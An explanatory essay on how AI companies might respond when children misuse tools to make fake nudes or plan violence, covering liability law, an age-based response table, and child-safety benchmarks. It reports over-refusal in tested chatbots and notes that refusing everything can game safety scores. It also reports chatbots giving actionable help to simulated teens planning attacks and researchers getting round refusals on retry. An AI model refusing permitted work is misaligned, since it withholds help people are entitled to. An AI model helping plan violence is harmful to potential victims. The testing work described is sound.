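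The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, is better for victims. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. The maker's liability also isn't reduced when a third party's act contributed to the harm, so a company could not lower what it owes by blaming the boy who used its app.

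However, the directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a girl who was humiliated may have a claim if it left her with an anxiety disorder, but not if she didn't become ill. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The EU's AI Act bans nudify systems but gives victims no right to compensation. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over negligent uses of AI.

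### Does a likely child user raise the duty of care?

Companies should expect teenagers to use their tools. Courts have already dealt with predictable misuse by children in cases about physical products. *Moning v. Alfono* (1977) concerned an 11-year-old boy in Michigan who fired a pellet from a cheap slingshot and blinded a playmate in one eye. The state's Supreme Court held that the maker and sellers owed the playmate a duty of care, and that a jury should decide whether marketing slingshots directly to children was reasonable.

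A product meant for adults can also create such a duty. In *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* (2003), a two-year-old in Pennsylvania had taken a lighter from his mother's purse and started a fire that killed him and two other people. The state's Supreme Court rejected a claim that didn't require proof of fault, because children were not the lighter's intended users. But it allowed a negligence claim, since the maker could foresee that children would play with lighters. By analogy, an AI company's adults-only rule would not by itself defeat a negligence claim.

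Unlike a toddler with a lighter, who doesn't mean to hurt anyone, a boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate does so intentionally. Courts have also disagreed about liability for slingshot injuries. In *Bojorquez v. House of Toys* (1976), a California court refused to hold a seller liable for an injury, partly because the danger was obvious and banning slingshots was up to legislators.

AI companies can also reply that an independent wrongdoer broke the chain of causation between their product and the harm. *James v. Meow Media* (2002) supports this argument. After a 14-year-old in Kentucky killed three pupils at his school, the victims' parents sued companies behind video games, a film and websites he had used. A federal appeals court rejected the claims, finding that the companies could not have foreseen his reaction.

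This defence is much weaker when the wrongdoing is the risk that made the product unsafe. *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022) concerned a feature that displayed a user's speed. A driver who was allegedly speeding to record it crashed into another car, and the injured man sued Snapchat. Georgia's Supreme Court held that a designer's duty can include reducing the risk of foreseeable misuse, even unlawful misuse, but left causation to the lower court. The maker of a nudify app is in a worse position than Snapchat, because many of its customers want the app to make fake nude images of people without their consent.

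A company that runs a general chatbot has a better defence, because a request for help with code, like the Bandai suspect's, probably looks like thousands of harmless ones, whatever the user's age.

The likely age of users therefore matters most for products between these two, such as a photo editor that is popular with teenagers and has many lawful uses. Its maker can expect some 14-year-olds to use it to make fake nudes of classmates, even if it may not expect a particular adult customer to do this to a colleague. Refusing such edits would be a small burden for the maker.

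## Building and testing a response that depends on age

When a photo editor refuses a boy's request for a fake nude image of a classmate, it prevents one picture, but its maker still has to decide whether to warn him, lock a feature, tell his parents, ban him or call the police. In a differentiated response, the editor refuses everyone who makes such a request, and the user's likely age affects only these later decisions.

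Companies need this separation because their age estimates are often wrong. If a system refused young users less often, a wrong age estimate could lead it to produce a fake nude or a working attack program. When age affects only the follow-up, a wrong estimate means a child is penalized too harshly or an adult too mildly, and a reviewer may still be able to correct that. A company can be stricter with minors, as OpenAI is about weapons, but it should never be more willing to help with something harmful because the user seems young.

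### Which response for whom

A company could set out its responses like this:

| What the user did | Probably a child | Age unclear | Probably an adult | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no threat or sale | Explanation, short lesson, feature locked for a day | Feature locked until a person has looked at the case | Ban, and referral if the attempt may be a crime | Software for the lesson, a reviewer for anything harsher |
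| New attempt after a warning | Feature locked for a month, notice to a parent or another safe adult | Feature locked, full review | Ban and referral | Reviewer |
| Several victims, blackmail or sale | Account suspended, referral to child protection or the police | Account suspended, urgent review | Ban and police referral | Child-protection specialist |
| A sexual image of a real child exists | CyberTipline report with the age estimate | The same | The same | US law |
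| Someone is in immediate danger | Police | Police | Police | Reviewer on call |

The user's age affects the response most on a first attempt at misuse, and less as the harm gets worse. It doesn't delay a call to the police when somebody is in immediate danger.

To measure repetition, the company should count attempts made after a warning, not every refused prompt. A boy who tries five wordings in two minutes may be acting on a single impulse, but if he comes back a week after a warning, he has had time to think.

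Reviewers of serious cases need training in child protection as well as in the company's rules. They should judge how serious the act is before they see the predicted age, so that a guess of "13" doesn't make a threat look like a joke. Two reviewers should agree before the company contacts the police, unless the danger is immediate.

In 2025, a weapons-detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil. Jiao and colleagues call the software's error ordinary and blame the severity of the incident on the escalation procedure, which did not require a person to confirm the detection before the armed response.

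A 13-year-old must also be able to use the appeals process. The notice should state in plain words what the company thinks the user did and whether it treated the user as an adult. Someone who didn't make the first decision should hear the appeal. An adult mistaken for a child has no reason to appeal lenient treatment, so most appeals about age will come from children treated as adults, or from adults pretending to be children. Because many children have no identity document, the company could accept confirmation from a parent or a school, but it shouldn't contact either without the child's agreement just to settle an appeal.

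### The cost of each mistake

Suppose the company has to choose between an educational response and a ban with a referral to the police. Let *p* be the probability that the user is a child. The costs here are invented for illustration:

| | The user is a child | The user is an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Educational response | 1 | 5 |
| Ban and referral | 10 | 1 |

The expected loss is the average of the losses for each age, weighted by how likely that age is. For the educational response it is *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. For the ban and referral it is 10*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. Education has the lower expected loss when 5 − 4*p* is less than 1 + 9*p*, which is true when *p* exceeds 4/13, or about 0.31.

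So education can be the better choice even when the user is more likely to be an adult. This assumes that a needless police referral of a child is much worse than letting an adult off once. Someone who thinks adult abusers do more damage might set the cost of letting one off at 20 instead of 5, which raises the threshold to 19/28, or about 0.68. Disagreements about the right response are often about these costs, and writing them down at least makes that clear.

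Human review is a third option. Suppose a review adds a loss of 2 and always leads to the right response, which has a loss of 1. The total loss is then 3 whatever the user's age, and review is the best choice when *p* is between 2/9 (about 0.22) and 1/2. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the true range would be narrower.

When a victim is threatened, the company should be surer that the user is a child before it chooses education over referral. If a referral would prevent an expected harm of *t* to the victim, whatever the user's age, then choosing education adds *t* to the expected harm, and the threshold rises to (4 + *t*)/13. If *t* is 5, the company should choose education only when it is at least 69% sure that the user is a child. If *t* is more than 9, it should refer even a user it knows to be 13. Serious threats easily reach that level. For example, if an attack would do 1,000 units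 of harm on this scale and a referral lowers its probability by one percentage point, *t* is 10.

The formula also shows when an age prediction is useless. In the earlier example of a weak predictor, 46% of the users it didn't flag were still minors. With the original two options and costs, education would be the better choice for both flagged and unflagged users, so the company would have no reason to run the prediction.

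### Impostors, unequal errors and angry victims

Lenient treatment gives adults a reason to pose as children, even though the system still refuses their requests. Suppose 80 children and 20 adults posing as children make the same request. With the figures above, education remains the better response until the number of adults passes 180. If word of the lenient treatment spreads among abusers, education could stop being the better response even if children's behavior doesn't change.

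A company can make posing as a child less attractive by allowing only one educational response per person, as far as it can link accounts. It can also ignore claims about age that first appear after the refusal. Months of homework questions are better evidence that a user is a child than a claim to be 13 made a minute after trying to generate a nude image of a stranger.

Errors may also differ between groups. Suppose the system mistakes 10% of child misusers in one group for adults, and 20% in another group of the same size. Children in the second group would be twice as likely to be treated as adults for the same behaviour, but the average error of 15% would hide this. Language is one likely cause. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) found that the safety behaviour of chatbots responding to children aged 7 to 11 was uneven across languages and countries.

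To find such differences, a company has to know which group each user belongs to, but few people would want it to record the ethnicity of children it suspects of misconduct. It could measure the errors on paid volunteers instead, though volunteers may write differently from misusers.

Victims may object most strongly. A girl who learns that the boy got a ten-minute lesson could reasonably conclude that the company doesn't take what he did to her seriously. The table above addresses this objection only in part, by treating cases that involve threats, sales or several victims as serious whatever the offender's age.

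The company can do more for the girl directly. It can block copies of any picture that exists, preserve evidence in case she goes to the police, and tell her that it has acted, without revealing the boy's penalty. Companies usually let people they have punished appeal, and she should be able to ask for a new review too. Her reason is at least as good, because she may know about other pictures or earlier harassment.

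If the system refused and no picture exists, the girl probably doesn't know about the attempt. Telling her could frighten her over a picture that was never made, but silence leaves her unprepared if the boy turns to another app. Silence is probably better after a single refused attempt, but not if he has named her repeatedly or threatened her.

### What existing tests measure

Researchers have built several benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts with a way to score the answers) for chatbots that children use. These mostly test whether the answers could harm the child.

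| Test | Size | Does it cover harm by the child? |
|---|---|---|
| *MinorBench* | 299 prompts, six models | A little, mixed with other dangers |
| *Safe-Child-LLM* | 200 prompts, eight model families | Yes, mixed with self-harm and other risks |
| *SproutBench* | 1,283 prompts, 47 models | Yes, in a few separate categories |
| CCDH and CNN, 2025 | 720 responses, ten chatbots | Yes, planned violence only |
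| CCDH, 2026 | 120 prompts, ChatGPT | No |

*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) has six categories of about 50 prompts each: danger, sexual content, profanity, hate, self-harm and substance use. Many of the danger prompts involve acts that mainly put the child at risk, such as microwaving a phone. But the category's definition also covers violence and property damage, and one example in the hate category is a child who wants to use a racial slur on a classmate.

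The results depended heavily on the chatbot's instructions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, refused 4.3% of the prompts when its instructions only described it as a teaching assistant for children, but 97.0% when it was instructed to help 12-year-olds with maths and ignore anything irrelevant. Adding a reminder to keep answers safe for a 12-year-old lowered its refusal rate to 89.3%, and the other five models also refused less. The best scores therefore came largely from restricting the chatbot to maths, which would also stop it from answering a harmless question about dinosaurs. MinorBench has no set of harmless questions to measure this over-refusal.

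Khoo and colleagues also read real school chat logs, which are rarer than the benchmark and in some ways more useful. One set contained 282 prompts from a science class, and the other contained 26,525 from a general teaching chatbot. Some pupils asked about stabbing other students, pickpocketing a teacher or building a bomb, typically asking how to do it legally. The logs had no student identifiers, so it is unclear whether many children wrote these prompts or only a few. One teacher noticed far more inappropriate questions when pupils worked alone than when they worked in groups. Another said that pranksters "get bored of it very easily", which gives some support for short, dull refusals.

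In *Safe-Child-LLM*, Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) pay more attention to how a chatbot refuses. They adapted prompts from adult test sets for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, with topics from pranks on classmates to violence. They labelled each answer on a scale from 0 to 5 that separates a firm refusal with reasons from a vague one, which they argue may encourage a child to keep trying. A company could use the same scale to check its educational messages, although a high score wouldn't prove that a message changes behaviour.

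*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest distinction between harm to the child and harm by the child. It lists 40 prompts under "Malicious Use of AI" and 35 under "Social Engineering Testing", together about 6% of the total. (The stated total is 1,283 prompts, but the category counts add up to 1,186.) All 40 malicious-use prompts are for ages 7 to 12 and none are for ages 13 to 18, although most of the known sexual deepfake and hacking cases involve teenagers. The published averages combine these prompts with the rest. Llama 2, a 2023 model with a reputation for refusing harmless questions, got the highest overall score, and none of the six scoring scales measures over-refusal directly.

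### The violence test by CCDH and CNN

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN ran the largest test of how chatbots respond to simulated teenagers planning to harm others. In November and December 2025, their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Across 18 scenarios, the ten chatbots tested gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases.

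Results varied widely by company. Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses, Meta AI in 97% and ChatGPT in 61%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, which reprints a Guardian article. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses and often mentioned a crisis helpline.

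The scenarios resemble a real case from May 2025, in which a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three girls at his school after allegedly using a chatbot to write a manifesto and a plan.

Cueto reports in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* that the researchers analysed 720 responses. If each chatbot gave an equal share, that was 72 responses, or four per scenario. ChatGPT's 61% would then have a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from Perplexity but not from a chatbot at 55%.

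The personas' ages are less certain. Cueto writes that the fake profiles *included* minors, so some may have been adults, and Anthropic doesn't let anyone who admits to being 13 use Claude. The published results show that chatbots helped users who posed as violent teenagers, but they include no comparison with adults who made identical requests, so they don't show whether the stated age made any difference.

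"Assistance" is also a broad term. In a presentation for CCDH, Kaun (2026) counts maps of schools and places to buy weapons as assistance, though anyone can look some of these up. CCDH can fairly reply that a chatbot should have refused to give even public information because the users had given clues to their intentions. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards. Google said the tests used an older Gemini model. The percentages are a year old and probably don't describe the current chatbots.

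In 2026, CCDH tested ChatGPT again with simulated 13-year-olds, using four accounts in different countries. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that 41% of 120 prompts got harmful answers at first, and 82% did after researchers tried to get around the refusals. The prompts all concerned suicide and self-harm, eating disorders or drugs, but a test of harm to others should also include second attempts, because a refusal that fails on the next try provides little protection.

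### Changing only the age

A paired-prompt test would supply the comparison with adults that the violence test lacks. The tester sends the same harmful request from two accounts that differ only in the age signal, such as a birth date that makes one user 14 and the other 34. If the design works, the system refuses both, and only the follow-up differs. The tester then repeats this with legitimate requests, such as help with a school programming project, to see whether the younger account gets more refusals.

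For example, a tester might send 1,000 pairs of harmful requests. Pairs in which both accounts get a refusal, or both get help, don't show that age matters. Suppose that only the "child" gets help in 30 pairs, and only the "adult" does in 10. If age made no difference, those 40 pairs would split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in 300. The company would then know that its system is less safe when the user appears to be a child, which the design forbids.

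*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing example of such a test. It reports 1,050 automated experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, using prompts that suggested different ages. When the prompts stated a child's age, the chatbots estimated it with 93% to 99% accuracy. None of the five blocked a user it had identified as under 13, although their privacy policies barred such children (Google's made an exception for supervised accounts set up by a parent). Some chatbots insisted that the user wasn't a child while replying in childish language.

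That study used harmless prompts about sums, cartoons and school projects, so it can't show how a chatbot would respond to a child's harmful request. Figueira and colleagues also changed the spelling to suit the age. This makes the prompts more realistic, but it would make a paired test hard to interpret, because a filter may miss a threat just because it is misspelled. Testers would need to write both the child's and the adult's prompts in well-spelled and badly spelled versions.

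KIDBench, a benchmark by Arif and colleagues, comes close to a paired design. It compares prompts with no sign of age, prompts that hint that the user is a child, and prompts that state the user's age. Hints raised the models' safety scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. This is a welcome result for advice about a child's own wellbeing, but for a request to hurt someone else, a big improvement would mean that the model had been too willing to help when it didn't know the age.

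The teen and adult test accounts also need matching histories. The Youth AI Safety Institute got parental alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so testers who use new accounts could conclude that a safeguard doesn't exist when it just takes time to start working. The institute also sent the same prompts before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched. That comparison is useful, but it can't separate the effect of the teen settings from other changes to ChatGPT. Testers can isolate that effect by sending the same prompts from teen and adult accounts on the same day.

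### Measuring whether the response works

Three rates measure most of what can go wrong. The harmful-completion rate is the share of harmful requests that get harmful help, and the over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses. The misrouting rate is the share of misuse cases in which the follow-up doesn't suit the user's true age and the severity of the act.

A test should report both harmful responses and over-refusals, because developers can game either measure alone. For example, a chatbot that refuses everything gives no harmful responses. *LLM Safety for Children* (2025) reports two figures for six models: the share of conversations with at least one harmful response, and the share in which the model refuses. The models that did best still responded harmfully in 29.6% of conversations. Refusing may be correct in a risky conversation, so measuring over-refusal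 requires a separate set of harmless requests.

A company should count children misrouted as adults separately from adults misrouted as children. With the illustrative weights, each child treated as an adult adds 9 to the loss, and each adult treated as a child adds 4. A change that prevented two errors with adults but caused one more with a child would therefore reduce the total number of errors but increase the loss by 1.

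Testers also need a large enough sample to rely on a result with no failures. If a system refuses all 300 harmful requests in a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

A company could test whether an educational message stops anyone by randomly assigning different messages to users who have made a first, non-threatening attempt, and counting how many in each group try again within 30 days. None of the rates above measures this. One group might see a plain refusal and another a refusal with a short explanation of the harm to the person in the photo. Everyone would still be refused, and nobody's safety would depend on which message they saw. Trials of warnings on decoy websites used the same method.

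Suppose 20% of users try again after a plain refusal, and the company wants to detect a fall to 15%. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900 users.

Errors in age prediction increase this number. If a quarter of the users classified as children are adults who ignore the message, the overall fall shrinks from 5 points to 3.75, and each group needs about 1,650 users. A large chatbot company could probably recruit that many in weeks, but a small homework app might never reach that number.

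Fewer repeat attempts could also mean that the boys have moved to a nudify app. The company can't see this, so it needs evidence from outside its product. Saha and colleagues found that evaluations of safeguards for young people often measure technical performance instead of protection from harm, and a count of repeat attempts could easily have the same flaw.

Victims' outcomes are closer to what matters. When a victim reports a case, researchers could record how quickly the picture came down, whether it reappeared, whether the harassment stopped and whether she felt taken seriously. Few victims report to an AI company, so schools and police would have to contribute cases. Meta said it contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about potential school attack threats, according to the Irish Examiner, but that figure doesn't show what happened to anyone afterwards.

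### What the law lets testers do

The most direct test of whether a model can make CSAM is illegal in many countries. US law has no general exception for researchers, only a narrow defence for people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. That defence is little use for a test meant to produce hundreds of images, and even a tester who stops after one may already have committed a crime.

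In November 2025, the British government announced a change to the law that would let authorised testers, such as AI developers and child-protection charities, check whether models can produce this material. Requiring authorisation makes sense because abusers could use a general research exception as an excuse.

Others can use artificial pictures of adults to test whether a tool undresses people at all. A company can also replace its image model with a dummy that produces nothing, then check whether a forbidden request reaches the dummy. This tests the filters in front of the model without creating an image, but it doesn't test the model's own refusals or the filters that inspect its output. Testing whether a model helps with threats or hacking raises fewer legal problems, as long as nobody carries out the plan or attacks a real system.

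American rules for federally funded studies with minors usually require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. A boy who has tried to make a fake nude is unlikely to ask a parent for permission to join a study about it, so the children who take part will differ from the likely misusers the safeguards are designed for. An ethics board can sometimes waive the parent's permission. Researchers may also have to report abuse that they learn about, and they must explain this before a child discloses anything.

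Those rules generally don't cover a company that tests messages on its own users with its own money. It should get an independent ethics review anyway, because the participants are children who may have attempted a crime, and the results could become evidence against them.

Using adults who pose as teenagers avoids most of these problems, which is why most chatbot tests rely on them. But a tester's idea of how a 14-year-old writes could be as misleading as the posed conversations used to train some classifiers. Anonymised school logs like those in *MinorBench* would help make the test prompts more realistic.

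### What outside auditors could see

An auditor using ordinary accounts can see refusals, warnings, bans and any messages sent to a linked parent, but not the predicted age, the classifier's score, the reviewer's reasons or any report to the police. If the company bans an account registered to a 14-year-old, nobody outside the company can tell whether the age prediction failed or the company bans users of any age for that request.

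Even identifying the model can be difficult. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that ChatGPT's app was safer than the version developers can connect to their own software. But the two mostly ran different models, so the auditors couldn't tell whether the difference came from the app's extra protections or the model. They argue for a law requiring companies to show they meet minimum standards.

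To check a response that depends on age, auditors would need a list of model versions, test accounts whose age signal they can set, and a random sample of real cases with names removed. The sample should include dismissed flags as well as bans, so that auditors can find threats that reviewers missed. Auditors should also be able to compare predicted ages with confirmed ones for some of the users in the sample.

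A convincing threat sent as a test could bring armed police to the tester's home. The company could keep a list of test accounts to prevent this, but then it could also treat those accounts better than real ones. An independent body could hold the list instead, and the company's reviewers would check it only after deciding to call the police but before making the call.
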